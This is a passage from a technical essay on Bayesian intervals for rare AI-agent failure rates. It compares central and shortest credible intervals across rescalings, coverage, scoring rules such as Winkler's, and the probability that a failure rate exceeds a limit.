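An evaluator can express a failure rate as a percentage of runs, a point on a logarithmic graph, one failure in so many runs, or the chance that the agent fails at least once in a year of use. The main argument for the central interval is that it covers the same failure rates in all of these forms, while the shortest interval covers different rates depending on the form in which the evaluator computes it.

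### Why quantiles carry over and densities do not

An increasing rescaling, such as taking logarithms, keeps failure rates in the same order, so the probability of being below any given rate does not change. If the failure rate has a 97.5% probability of being below U, then its logarithm has a 97.5% probability of being below log U. The ends of the central interval are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, so converting them gives the central interval on the new scale. This also works for a rescaling that reverses the order, such as from failures per run to runs per failure, except that the two ends swap.

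The shortest interval depends on density, which is probability divided by width, and rescaling changes widths but not probabilities. After 1,000 clean runs with a uniform prior, the failure rate has a 1% probability of being between 0.001% and 0.002%, and a 23% probability of being between 0.1% and 0.2%. On the ordinary scale, the second band is 100 times as wide as the first, so its average density is about a quarter of the first's. On a logarithmic scale, the bands are equally wide because each spans a doubling, so the second band's average density is about 24 times the first's.

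Etz, Chávez de la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, explain this with the cumulative probability curve, whose height at any value is the probability of being below that value. Density is the slope of this curve. Stretching part of the horizontal axis flattens the curve there without changing its height.

In symbols, suppose φ = g(θ) is an increasing rescaling of the failure rate θ, and g′(θ) is its slope. The density on the new scale is

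density of φ = (density of θ) / g′(θ)

Dividing the density by g′(θ) corrects for the change of variables. When g′ is constant, as in a change from percentages to failures per million runs, the correction is the same everywhere and the shortest interval covers the same rates as before. For the natural logarithm, g′(θ) is 1/θ, so the correction multiplies the density by θ. After n runs with no failures, the density on the ordinary scale is proportional to (1 − θ)ⁿ, which peaks at a rate of 0. On the log scale it is proportional to θ(1 − θ)ⁿ, which peaks at a rate of 1/(n + 1), or about 0.1% after 1,000 runs.

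### A clean test on the log scale

To find the shortest 95% interval on the log scale, an evaluator needs two rates with equal log-scale density and 95% of the probability between them. In the Poisson approximation, with λ = nθ, the log-scale density after zero failures is λe^(−λ). It is equal at λ = 0.042 and λ = 4.77, which have 95% of the probability between them. Converted back to failure rates, the results are:

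- shortest on the rate scale: 0 to 3.00/n
- shortest on the log scale: 0.042/n to 4.77/n
- central on either scale: 0.025/n to 3.69/n

The upper end of the log-scale interval is 59% higher than that of the rate-scale interval and 29% higher than that of the central interval. The rate-scale interval excludes 5% of the probability, all at the top, while the log-scale interval excludes 0.9% at the top and 4.1% at the bottom. The shortest interval therefore has the lowest of the three upper ends when computed on the rate scale and the highest when computed on the log scale.

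An interval that starts at a rate of 0 is infinitely long on the log scale, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The shortest interval on that scale therefore never includes 0, no matter how many runs the agent completes without failing.

The values 0.042 and 4.77 are also the ends of the rate-scale shortest interval after one failure, because multiplying the density by θ changes its shape exactly as one more observed failure would. In the Poisson approximation, the log-scale shortest interval after k failures is the rate-scale shortest interval after k + 1. The two intervals also contain the same probability, since integration by parts shows that the probabilities differ only by the change in a term that has the same value at both ends. One more failure changes the interval less as failures accumulate, so the effect of the scale fades. The log-scale upper end is 34% higher than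 the rate-scale one after one failure, 19% higher after three and 7% higher after ten.

### The chance of at least one failure

A company that plans to use an agent m times may care most about the chance that it leaks customer data at least once. If the runs are independent, this chance is

q = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵐ

After n clean runs, the probability that the failure rate exceeds θ is (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺¹. Rewriting this in terms of q gives the probability that q exceeds any value s:

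(1 − s)^((n + 1)/m)

After 1,000 clean runs and with m = 1,001 planned uses, the exponent is 1 and q is uniformly distributed between 0% and 100%. Every interval 95 percentage points wide then contains 95% of the probability, so no single interval, such as 0% to 95% or 5% to 100%, is the shortest.

A small change in m breaks the tie. With 1,000 planned uses, the density of q is highest at 0%, and the shortest interval is 0% to 95%, which converts to a failure rate of 0% to 0.299%. With 1,002 planned uses, the density is highest at 100%, and the shortest interval is 5% to 100%, which converts to a failure rate of 0.005% to 100%. Adding two planned uses removes the upper limit on the failure rate, although the test and the posterior are the same.

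With m = 10,010, the shortest interval for q is about 40% to 100%, even though the shortest interval for the failure rate starts at 0. The central interval for q is about 22% to almost 100%, which is exactly what converting the central interval for the failure rate, 0.0025% to 0.368%, gives.

The table shows four scales on which an evaluator might compute the shortest 95% interval after 1,000 clean runs.

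| Scale | Shortest interval on that scale | The same interval as a failure rate | Probability left out below / above, in terms of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0% to 0.299% | 0% to 0.299% | 0% / 5% |
| Logarithm of the rate (base 10) | −4.37 to −2.32 | 0.004% to 0.475% | 4.1% / 0.9% |
| Runs per failure | 94 to 19,500 | 0.005% to 1.07% | 5.0% / 0.002% |
| Chance of a failure in 10,010 uses | 40% to 100% | 0.005% to 100% | 5% / 0% |

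The central interval is 0.0025% to 0.368% on all four scales, or one failure in about 39,500 runs to one in 272.

A drawback of this consistency is that the central interval's awkward lower end carries over too. Few readers would worry about a lower end of 0.0025%, but the same rate expressed as a 22% chance of at least one leak looks like a serious warning. Both the 22% and the 40% in the shortest interval for q come from the uniform prior, not from any failures in the test.

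### A verdict that changes with the scale

The choice of scale can also change a decision. Etz and colleagues show this for Kruschke's rule for testing whether a quantity differs from a reference value. The user chooses a range of values that are practically the same as the reference value. If the shortest 95% interval lies entirely outside that range, the user concludes that the quantity differs. If the interval and the range partly overlap, the user withholds judgement.

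In the example, three siblings train a hamster to smell whether cheese is safe to eat, and it gets 32 of 47 pieces right. They count any success rate θ between 47% and 53% as guessing, and they all use a uniform prior. One sibling computes the shortest interval for the success rate, 54.2% to 80.0%, and concludes that the hamster can tell the difference. Another uses log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and reaches the same conclusion by a narrow margin. The third uses odds, θ/(1 − θ), for which the guessing range is 0.887 to 1.128 and the shortest interval is 1.02 to 3.61. These ranges overlap, so the third sibling withholds judgement. The story is fictional, but the counts come from the paper in which Kruschke first described the rule.

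Etz and colleagues suggest replacing the shortest interval with one based on quantiles. The central interval for the hamster's success rate is about 53.8% to 79.6%, or odds of 1.16 to 3.90. It lies outside the guessing range on all three scales, so the siblings would agree.

This makes the rule consistent, so people with the same data, model and prior reach the same conclusion even if they express the result differently, but that conclusion can still be wrong.

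Central intervals agree across scales only when evaluators share a posterior, so this agreement does not help those who start with different priors. Scale also matters when choosing a prior. Robert and Rousseau (2018), in *On Bayesian Data Analysis*, point out that a uniform prior on a binomial rate becomes a bell-shaped curve on the log-odds scale. An evaluator who starts with a flat prior on log-odds has therefore made a different assumption. If no failures occur in the test, that prior does not produce a valid posterior, because the total probability near a rate of zero is infinite.

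### Choosing one natural scale

Kruschke acknowledges that shortest intervals depend on the scale but does not consider this a serious problem. In the blog post *decisions from posterior distributions* (2013), he argues that researchers usually choose a scale because it is meaningful and want to know which values are credible on that scale, so the shape of the density on a scale nobody uses is irrelevant.

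This defence is reasonable for failure rates. If every leak does equal harm, the expected harm is proportional to the failure rate, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points matters equally anywhere on the scale. An evaluator can also compute the interval for the failure rate and convert its endpoints for readers who prefer another form. The converted interval still has a 95% probability of containing the true value, although it may no longer be the shortest on the new scale.

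Etz and colleagues reply that using a single scale consistently does not make the choice of scale less arbitrary. In their view, a parameter is only a label for a process that generates data, and the same process can have many labels. They quote the statistician José Bernardo, who called any feature of a posterior that changes with the scale "completely illusory".

A summary can be useful even if it changes with the scale, as the posterior mean does. After 1,000 clean runs, the mean failure rate is 0.1%, but the mean number of runs per failure is infinite. Multiplying the mean failure rate by the number of planned runs still gives the expected number of failures.

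This is a difficulty for AI evaluations because more than one scale is meaningful. The failure rate is a natural scale when harms add up. The chance of at least one failure is natural when a single failure would be a catastrophe, and that chance depends on how often people will use the system. A log scale is natural when evaluators compare agents whose failure rates differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Many statistical models use log-odds, which are almost the same as the logarithm of the failure rate when failures are rare, so software may compute the shortest interval on that scale unless the evaluator converts the results first.

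The usual complaint about central intervals also depends on the scale. In the comments on *Shortest posterior intervals*, a reader pointed out that the asymmetry behind Gelman's choice in the antibody study changes with the scale. Gelman answered that the boundary at zero also mattered, and the reader replied that this depends on the scale too. On the log scale, for example, a failure rate of zero is at minus infinity.

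### Measuring length without choosing a scale

Statisticians have also tried to keep the idea behind the shortest interval while removing its dependence on the scale. Which interval is shortest depends on how length is measured, and choosing a scale amounts to choosing that measure. Evans and Shakhatreh (2008), in *Optimal properties of some Bayesian inferences*, show that if a smooth posterior covers the whole number line, as the posterior for log-odds does, any 95% interval is the shortest on some scale. They construct this scale by stretching the line a little more than would flatten the posterior density, by an amount that grows with the distance from the interval's midpoint. The rescaled density is then highest at the midpoint and falls off evenly towards both ends. This scale depends on the data, so no one would choose it in advance, but Evans and Shakhatreh see no clear general way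 to rule such scales out.

Druilhet and Marin (2007), in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*, propose measuring length with the Jeffreys measure, which is based on Fisher information. Fisher information describes how well data can distinguish neighbouring values. For a single run with failure rate θ, it is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). It is large near zero, where a small change in the rate makes a large relative difference to the number of failures. The method divides the posterior density by the square root of the Fisher information and keeps the rates with the highest results. A change of scale multiplies both quantities by the same factor, which cancels, so the method keeps the same rates on any scale. For rare failures, this is nearly the same as finding the shortest interval on a square-root scale.

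In the simplest example, the event occurs in a single trial, and the prior on its probability is uniform. The posterior density peaks at a probability of 100% on the ordinary scale, 67% on the log-odds scale and 33% on the odds scale. If the density is taken relative to the Jeffreys measure instead, it peaks at 75% on all three scales.

For zero failures in n runs with a uniform prior, the Jeffreys-measure interval is about 0.006/n to 3.13/n, which is close to the shortest interval on the rate scale but just excludes zero. Druilhet and Marin also consider using the Jeffreys measure as the prior, which for a failure rate is Beta(½, ½). The prior and the length measure then cancel, and the interval becomes 0 to 1.92/n. Removing the dependence on scale therefore does not settle whether the interval should include zero.

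Bernardo (2005), in *Intrinsic credible regions*, instead selects rates by the expected loss from reporting them. The loss measures how much predictions made from the reported rate differ from those made from the true rate. Averaging it over the posterior gives each candidate rate an expected loss, and the region consists of the rates with the lowest expected losses. Changing the scale does not change the predictions, so the region contains the same rates on every scale.

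The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, can give different values depending on whether it averages over the outcomes expected at the true rate or at the reported rate. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (Vehtari, 2021) compares the results for ten trials with no events and a Beta(½, ½) prior. Averaging at the true rate gives a 95% interval of 0% to 30.5%, while averaging at the reported rate gives 0% to 17.1%. Bernardo's version uses whichever divergence is smaller and also gives 0% to 17.1%.

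The wider interval starts at about 0.015%, which was rounded to zero in print. It cannot include exactly 0, because reporting that rate would mean predicting that failures are impossible, and the loss would be infinite if one could occur. The central interval with the same prior is 0.005% to 21.7%, and its upper end lies between those of the other two. None of these intervals depends on the scale, but an evaluator who uses intrinsic regions still has to choose a loss function, and the upper end of one region is almost 80% higher than that of the other.

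### Ranking rates by evidence

The relative belief approach compares each rate's density after the test with its density before. Evans and Jang (2024), in *Relative belief inferences from decision theory*, define the relative belief ratio as

RB(θ) = posterior density at θ / prior density at θ

A ratio above 1 is evidence for a rate, because the test made that rate more plausible, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. Changing the scale divides both the prior and posterior densities by g′(θ), so the ratio stays the same. A 95% relative belief region contains the rates with the highest ratios, up to a total posterior probability of 95%.

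By Bayes' theorem, the ratio equals the likelihood of θ, which is the probability of the observed data at that rate, divided by the average likelihood under the prior. That average is the same for every θ, so the ratio ranks rates by their likelihood. The prior affects how far down the ranking the region extends, but not the order.

After n clean runs, the likelihood is (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is highest at a rate of 0 and falls steadily as the rate rises, so the region starts at 0. With a uniform prior, its upper end is the 95% quantile of the posterior, so the region is 0 to 3.00/n on every scale. After 1,000 clean runs, the evaluator could report a failure rate of at most 0.299% or at most one failure in 335 runs, and both would describe the same region.

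This is the same interval as the shortest one on the rate scale, but with a different justification. It includes zero because no other rate makes a clean test more probable, whatever scale the evaluator uses. Evans and Shakhatreh explain why the two intervals coincide. Among all regions with the same posterior probability, the relative belief region has the smallest prior probability. Under a uniform prior, an interval's prior probability is its length on the rate scale, so this region is also the shortest.

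The shortest interval and the relative belief region can differ under other priors. Under the Beta(2, 10) prior, which the previous section used as an example, the shortest interval after 1,000 clean runs starts at about 0.004%, while the relative belief region runs from 0 to 0.468%. The relative belief region also starts at 0 under the Beta(1.01, 1.01) prior.

In *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, Evans and Zheng (2026) go further and argue that any range presented as a summary of the evidence must respect the likelihood ranking, so it may not leave out a value that makes the data more probable than some value it includes. They apply this to the Feldman–Cousins interval, a confidence interval that particle physicists use for quantities that cannot be negative. A measurement of 1.70 with a standard error of 1 gives a 95% interval of 0.06 to 3.66. This excludes 0.05 and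 includes 3.6, although 0.05 is closer to the measurement and so has a higher likelihood.

The central interval after a test with no failures breaks the same rule, because it excludes the lowest failure rates. But the rule applies only to a range meant to show which rates the data support best. An evaluator may instead want a range that the true rate is as likely to be above as below, which the central interval provides. Ranking rates by likelihood also ignores any good reason to believe that the agent sometimes fails, so the relative belief region includes zero even when the prior gives rates near zero very little probability.

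Relative belief also limits when an evaluator should report a 95% region. Evans and Jang accept such a region only if every rate in it has a ratio above 1, because a ratio below 1 means the test results are evidence against that rate. After ten clean runs with a uniform prior, the ratio is above 1 only for rates below 21.3%, which have a total posterior probability of 93%. The 95% region extends to 23.8%, so it fails the condition. It takes at least 16 clean runs for the region to meet it. After 1,000 clean runs, the ratio is above 1 for all rates below 0.69%, well above the region's upper end of 0.299%.

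This cutoff depends heavily on the prior. Suppose an evaluator is sure that the agent fails in less than 1% of runs and spreads the prior evenly between 0% and 1%. After 1,000 clean runs, the posterior is almost identical to the one from the original uniform prior, which had almost no probability above 1%, so the 95% region is still 0% to 0.299%. But the average chance of a clean test rises from 0.1% to about 10%, because the prior no longer includes high failure rates. A rate counts as supported only if it makes a clean test more probable than this average, and only rates below 0.230% do. Evans and Jang's condition would therefore rule out the 95% region, and the evaluator could report only 0% to 0.230%, which has a probability of 90%.

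## How often each interval contains the true rate, and how intervals are scored

The arguments about density and scale concern intervals computed from one test result. Statisticians also compare methods by their coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate over many repetitions of a test. A 95% credible interval may not have 95% coverage at every true rate, and when failures are rare, the central and shortest intervals miss the true rate in different directions.

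### Coverage when failures are rare

Coverage at a fixed rate can be calculated without simulation. The binomial model gives the probability of each count k, and each count gives a known interval. Adding up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain the true rate θ gives

coverage(θ) = sum of P(k | θ) over every k whose interval contains θ

The calculations below use the Poisson approximation, with λ = nθ as the expected number of failures. In 1,000 runs, λ = 1 corresponds to a failure rate of 0.1%.

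With the uniform prior, the central 95% interval for λ starts at 0.025 after no failures and 0.242 after one. If the true λ is just below 0.242, only the interval from a test with no failures contains it. Such a test has probability e^(−0.242), so the coverage is about 78%. If the true λ is below 0.025, every interval starts above it, and the coverage is zero. For example, an agent that fails once in 50,000 runs has λ = 0.02 in a test of 1,000 runs, so the central interval would never contain its true rate, however often evaluators repeated the test.

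The shortest interval starts at 0 after no failures and at 0.042 after one. These lower starting points keep its coverage above 95% for every λ up to 3.00, the upper end of the interval after no failures. Just above 3.00, 5% of tests still find no failures, and their intervals now miss the true rate. Another 1.2% of tests find eight or more failures and give intervals that start above the true rate, so coverage drops to 93.8%.

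The table shows both intervals for tests of 1,000 runs. A high-side miss means the true rate is above the reported interval, and a low-side miss means it is below.

| True failure rate | Central: coverage | Central: high-side / low-side misses | Shortest: coverage | Shortest: high-side / low-side misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 0% | 0% / 100% | 98.0% | 0% / 2.0% |
| 0.024% | 78.7% | 0% / 21.3% | 97.5% | 0% / 2.5% |
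| 0.1% | 92.0% | 0% / 8.0% | 98.1% | 0% / 1.9% |
| 0.3% | 96.6% | 0% / 3.4% | 93.8% | 5.0% / 1.2% |
| 0.37% | 94.0% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 96.2% | 2.5% / 1.4% |

At the lowest rates, the shortest interval contains the true rate much more often than the central interval does. When the central interval misses there, the true rate is always below it, so the report makes the agent look worse than it is. The shortest interval more often misses because the true rate is above it, which understates the risk. When the true rate is between 0.299% and 0.368%, the shortest interval misses this way in every clean test, while the central interval never does.

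With a flat prior on λ, the posterior probability that λ exceeds a value U after k failures equals the chance of seeing k or fewer failures when the true λ is U. This limits how often an interval falls entirely below the true λ. The central interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior probability above its upper end after every count, so it falls below the true λ at most 2.5% of the time. The shortest interval leaves up to 5% above its upper end, so it can miss in this direction twice as often.

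No such limit holds on the low side. The posterior probability that λ is below L after k failures equals the chance of seeing k + 1 or more failures when λ is L, but the interval misses a true rate just below L whenever the test finds k or more. After one failure, the central interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior probability below its lower end of 0.242, yet an agent whose λ is just below 0.242 fails at least once in 21.5% of tests. The uniform prior raises the lower end as if the test had found one more failure than it did.

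The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem. In the Poisson approximation, it has the same upper end as the central interval, and its lower end after k failures is the central interval's lower end after k − 1 failures. The upper end of the central interval is therefore almost exactly equal to a limit with a coverage guarantee.

How often an interval misses the true rate does not show how far off it is. At a true rate of 0.3%, the shortest interval from a clean test ends at 0.299%, so it misses by 0.001 percentage points, too little to affect any decision. At 0.36%, it misses by 0.06 points, but only 2.7% of tests would be clean at that rate.

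### Setting the lower end to zero

The central interval never contains the true rate when that rate is very low, but setting the interval's lower end to 0 after a test with no failures fixes this. Brown and colleagues make this change, keeping the upper end, to the central interval with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which they recommend for small samples. The *Jeffreys interval* routine in Boost, a widely used C++ library, also guards against this loss of coverage.

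A statistics notebook on CoCalc calls the replacement "an unnecessary hack". A Bayesian can reasonably object that moving the lower end to 0 adds back the 2.5% of probability that the central interval left out there. With the uniform prior and 1,000 runs without a failure, the repaired interval is 0% to 0.368%, which has a 97.5% probability of containing the failure rate. If an evaluator labels it "95%", that figure is the method's intended level, not the interval's posterior probability.

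With the uniform prior, the repair raises coverage from zero to at least 97.5% when λ is below 0.025. Coverage still falls to 78% just below λ = 0.242, because that dip comes from the interval after one failure, which the repair doesn't change. With the Jeffreys prior the dip is shallower, with coverage of about 90% just below λ = 0.108. Brown and colleagues also examine a modified Jeffreys interval that corrects sharp drops in coverage near 0 and 1.

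Changing the lower end also does not make the interval less likely to fall entirely below the true rate. After a test with no failures, the central interval with the Jeffreys prior ends at about 2.51/n, well below the 3.69/n from the uniform prior. An agent with a true rate just above 2.51/n passes without a failure 8% of the time, and its evaluators then report a range that is too low. The shortest interval with the Jeffreys prior ends at 1.92/n, and an agent with a true rate just above that passes without a failure 15% of the time. Brown and colleagues also considered this interval but did not recommend it.

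### What average coverage leaves out

Some comparisons average coverage over many true rates, which can hide the coverage at the lowest ones. Suppose each agent's true rate is drawn from the evaluator's prior. Then, whatever the count, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, so its average coverage is exactly 95%. This is true of the central interval, the shortest interval and any other interval that leaves out 5% of the posterior probability.

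In their main experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values of a language model's true accuracy from a uniform distribution and simulated 200 tests for each value at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this with five random seeds. The nominal 95% standard-error interval contained the true accuracy in only 92.5% of the 100-question tests, and less often in smaller tests. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior contained it about as often as stated at every size.

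The experiment is good evidence against the standard-error formula, but it cannot help an evaluator choose between central and shortest intervals. Bowyer and colleagues used central intervals by default. Because they drew the true accuracies from the uniform prior, shortest intervals would necessarily have had the same average coverage. They tried shortest intervals only for the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

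They also ran simulations in which the true accuracy did not come from the uniform prior. When it came from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, though less so as the number of questions grew. In another set, they fixed the accuracy at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 and simulated 3,000 tests for each value. The lowest error rate in this set was 5%, far above the rates of 0.1% or less that matter for rare failures.

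Even when the true error rate is 5%, the two intervals can have different coverage in a small test. With ten questions, an exact calculation gives coverage of 91.4% for the central interval and 98.8% for the shortest. The central interval excludes the true rate whenever the model makes two or more errors, because its lower end is then at least 6.0%. After two errors, the shortest interval starts at about 4.1%, so it still contains the true rate.

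Coverage at a particular rate also depends on how far that rate is from the centre of the prior. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) calculates the coverage of central 95% intervals at 101 evenly spaced true rates. Its prior is a bell curve on the log-odds scale, centred on a rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of 1. Coverage varies with the sample size, the true rate and its distance from 50%. On this scale, a failure rate of 0.3% is 5.8 standard deviations from the centre, so an evaluator who used this prior would be assuming that such a rate is almost impossible.

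An evaluator could instead require at least 95% coverage at every rate, which the Clopper–Pearson interval provides, but this makes the interval wider. Thulin (2012), in *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, points out that the Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate far more often than necessary at most rates, especially near 0 and 1, and proposes lowering its stated level until the average coverage is 95%. For 100 runs, with all rates weighted equally in the average, this means computing a 93.1% Clopper–Pearson interval. In a study where 4 of 96 vaccinated children caught influenza, a similar adjustment narrows the interval from 1.2–10.3% to 1.3–9.8%.

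Thulin notes that the choice of average matters, and suggests giving more weight to rates near 0 and 1 when the true rate is probably close to one of them. A uniform average is a poor guide for a commercial agent because rates below 0.3% make up only 0.3% of it. A method whose intervals never contained those rates would lose at most 0.3 percentage points of average coverage.

### Two ways to charge for a miss

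Coverage does not penalize width, so an interval from 0% to 100% has perfect coverage. To compare methods, statisticians use a loss that combines an interval's width with a penalty for missing the true rate. A lower loss is better, and the form of the penalty determines which interval is best.

The simplest loss is the interval's width plus a fixed penalty c if it misses the true rate, regardless of how far it misses. Raising the upper end U slightly adds 1 to the loss per unit of extra width and reduces the expected penalty by c × f(U) per unit, where f is the posterior density. Raising U therefore lowers the expected loss until f(U) falls to 1/c, and the same reasoning at the lower end gives f(L) = 1/c. The best interval is therefore the shortest one, which has equal density at both ends or, after a test with no failures, starts at 0.

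However, a fixed penalty does not produce a fixed probability. After 1,000 clean runs, the density at 0.299% is about 50, so a penalty of 1/50, or 2 percentage points of width, gives the shortest 95% interval. With one failure in 1,000 runs, the same penalty gives a shortest interval with a probability of 93.7%. After only ten clean runs, the density is at most 11, so widening the interval always adds more width than it removes in expected penalty. The best interval is then the single point 0%, so a much smaller test yields a much narrower range. Hofer and Held mention a paradox in an earlier score that combined width with coverage, and see its absence as an advantage of the score they use.

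That score, which Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, has a penalty that grows with the size of the miss. For a 95% interval it is

score = (U − L) + 40 × (distance from the interval to the true value)

where the distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. The multiplier is 2 divided by the 5% that the interval leaves out. Raising the upper end by a tiny amount still costs 1 per unit of width, but it now saves 40 for every case in which the true value is higher. The average saving is 40 × P(θ > U), which equals the cost when P(θ > U) = 2.5%. The lower end works the same way, so the best interval is the central one.

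With a uniform prior and no failures in 1,000 runs, the average score over the posterior is 0.468 percentage points for the central interval and 0.500 for the shortest (lower is better). The central interval is wider by 0.67 expected failures per 1,000 runs, but it halves the average penalty for true rates above the interval.

The choice between these losses depends on whether the size of a miss matters. For a failure rate it usually does, since a report of "at most 0.3%" is much more misleading if the true rate is 1% than if it is 0.31%. This favours Winkler's kind of penalty over the fixed one. However, his score penalises misses equally whether the true rate is above or below the interval. An evaluator who considers understated risk worse would give a larger penalty when the true rate is above it.

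### How the intervals score in practice

Hofer and Held used Winkler's score to compare eleven intervals for tests of 10 to 100 runs. For each true rate, they averaged the score over all possible counts. They then averaged over true rates, once with uniform weights and once with weights shaped like the Jeffreys prior, which are larger near 0 and 1.

When all true rates were weighted equally, the best three were the central interval with a uniform prior, the Wilson interval and the Agresti–Coull interval. The last two are confidence intervals that correct the standard-error formula. Wilson's computes the standard error at each candidate rate, and Agresti and Coull's adds about two failures and two passes to the data. The shortest interval with the Jeffreys prior was third from the bottom. With more weight on extreme rates, the central interval with the Jeffreys prior came first for tests of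 ten runs, and the shortest interval with the uniform prior second. Hofer and Held favour the Wilson interval and the shortest interval with the uniform prior for their good performance under both sets of weights.

The central interval whose prior matched the weights scored best each time, as it had to. Averaging the score over true rates with the prior as weights is the same as averaging the posterior expected score over the possible counts, and this interval minimises that expected score after every count. An evaluator can therefore learn only which weights were used from seeing which interval came first.

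In exact calculations with the uniform prior, shortest intervals score worse than central ones at a true rate of 50% and better near 0 and 1. Hofer and Held write the opposite. In a test of ten runs with a true rate of 50%, the average score is 0.60 for the central interval and 0.69 for the shortest. After two failures, the shortest interval ends at 48% and misses the true rate, while the central one ends at 52% and contains it. At a true rate of 1%, the averages are 0.35 for the central interval and 0.26 for the shortest. This pattern fits Hofer and Held's own rankings, where the shortest interval with the uniform prior does better when extreme rates have more weight.

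The same thing happens in the running example. The table gives average scores over repeated tests of 1,000 runs, in percentage points and using the Poisson approximation:

| True failure rate | Central interval | Shortest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.024% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.3% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 0.5% | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The shortest interval scores better in every row, even though the central interval has the best possible average score when the true rates come from the prior. This happens because a uniform prior gives almost no weight to rates this low. The prior shifts both ends of the interval up, and the shortest interval happens to cancel part of that shift. The result is a better reason to reconsider the prior than to prefer shortest intervals in general. An evaluator whose prior gave realistic weight to low rates would again get the best average score from the central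 interval.

The total also doesn't show the direction of the misses. At a true rate of 0.5%, high-side misses add 0.086 points to the shortest interval's average score and 0.035 to the central interval's. The shortest interval makes up for this by being narrower and having smaller low-side misses, but that may not satisfy an evaluator who is worried about understated risk.

Dalitz (2018), in *Construction of Confidence Intervals*, is more favourable to the shortest interval. He calculates coverage for tests of 100 runs and finds that the shortest interval with a uniform prior behaves much like the Wilson interval at most rates. Near 0 and 1, it is shorter than the Wilson interval and avoids that interval's low coverage. He concludes that the shortest interval has the best combination of coverage and length, and recommends the Wilson interval to anyone who needs a simple formula.

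However, he compares the shortest interval with the Wilson, standard-error, Clopper–Pearson and likelihood-ratio intervals, but not with the central credible interval, its closest alternative. His results therefore show that the shortest interval is a good method, but not that it is better than the central one. His measure of coverage also counts high-side and low-side misses equally. The good coverage he finds near zero agrees with the calculation for rare failures above, where the shortest interval gained its advantage by avoiding low-side misses.

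### Can a score reward honest reporting?

Scoring rules also create incentives, because a forecaster who knows the rule may report whichever interval has the best expected score. A good rule makes that the interval the organiser asked for. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule ensures that a forecaster who minimises the expected score always reports the quantity truthfully.

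Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that the central interval is elicitable, because its ends are quantiles. Many scores elicit quantiles. For example, the central interval remains the best report if the distances in Winkler's score are measured on a logarithmic scale. Winkler's version is essentially the only one that treats both sides alike and does not change when all values shift by the same amount. The M4 and M5 forecasting competitions and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub have used it or a rescaled version.

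Brehmer and Gneiting show that no such score exists for the shortest interval for several broad classes of distributions. An example they take from earlier work shows why. Forecast A spreads 95% of the probability evenly between 0 and 1, and 5% evenly between 2 and 5, so its shortest 95% interval is 0 to 1. Forecast B spreads the 95% evenly between 0 and 2 instead, so its shortest 95% interval is 0 to 2.

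Now suppose a forecaster believes A with 99.9% probability and B with 0.1%. The range from 0 to 1 holds slightly less than 95% of the combined probability, so the shortest 95% interval is 0 to 2. But the expected score of any fixed report is a weighted average of its expected scores under A and B. If "0 to 1" has a strictly better expected score than "0 to 2" under A, it will also have a better expected score under the combined belief when B's weight is small enough. The forecaster would then do better by reporting the wrong interval.

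This is consistent with the earlier result that a fixed penalty for a miss leads to a shortest interval, because the level of that interval changes with the distribution. Under the same penalty, the level dropped from 95% to 93.7% after one failure, so no single penalty produces the shortest 95% interval every time.

For forecasts of counts, the proof covers classes that include every single-peaked distribution with a given mode of 1 or more. For continuous quantities, it needs distributions with gaps, meaning stretches of zero probability next to the shortest interval. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a suitable score exists for classes in which the density is positive everywhere, such as mixtures of bell curves. The beta posteriors in the running example have no gaps between 0% and 100%, so the continuous result does not by itself rule out a score for them.

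A more basic difficulty is that nobody observes an agent's true failure rate θ, so a safety evaluator cannot score an interval against it the way a weather forecaster can score yesterday's interval against today's temperature. Hofer and Held could compute scores because they chose the true rates themselves. They acknowledge that Winkler's score has its guarantee only for central intervals, and that how to define such a guarantee for estimates of a fixed, unknown rate is still an open question.

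Evaluators can't observe the true failure rate, but they could forecast the number of failures in a second test, then run it and score the forecast. After 1,000 clean runs with a uniform prior, the probability of no failures in the next 1,000 runs is about 50%, the probability of one is about 25%, and the probability roughly halves with each further failure. The central 95% forecast is 0 to 5 failures, while the shortest range with at least 95% probability is 0 to 4. Brehmer and Gneiting's preference for central intervals applies directly to these forecasts, and would matter if a regulator or customer graded evaluators on how well their intervals predicted later failures. When an interval is for the failure rate itself and no later test will grade it, the lack of a truthful score is a much weaker objection to the shortest interval.

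## When the question is whether the rate is below a limit

A customer or regulator often wants to know whether an agent's failure rate is below some limit. Suppose the office-work agent may leak customer data in at most one task in 300, or 0.333%. After 1,000 runs without a leak, and with a uniform prior, the shortest 95% interval ends at 0.299% and the central one at 0.368%. An evaluator who passes agents only when the whole interval is below the limit would pass this agent with the shortest interval and fail it with the central one.

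### The probability of exceeding the limit

The posterior answers the customer's question without any interval. The exceedance probability is the posterior probability that the failure rate is above the limit. With a uniform prior and 1,000 clean runs, it is

(1 − 1/300)¹⁰⁰¹ = 3.5%

This number is the same whichever interval the evaluator prints and whatever scale the rate is on.

The two verdicts differ because the intervals imply different thresholds for the probability that the rate exceeds the limit. The central interval ends below the limit only if that probability is under 2.5%, while after a test with no failures the shortest interval does so if it is under 5%. The agent's probability is 3.5%, so only the shortest interval ends below the limit. Choosing between the intervals therefore means choosing how much risk of exceeding the limit is acceptable, but both thresholds come from the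 custom of reporting 95% intervals and a rule for splitting the other 5%, not from how harmful a leak would be.

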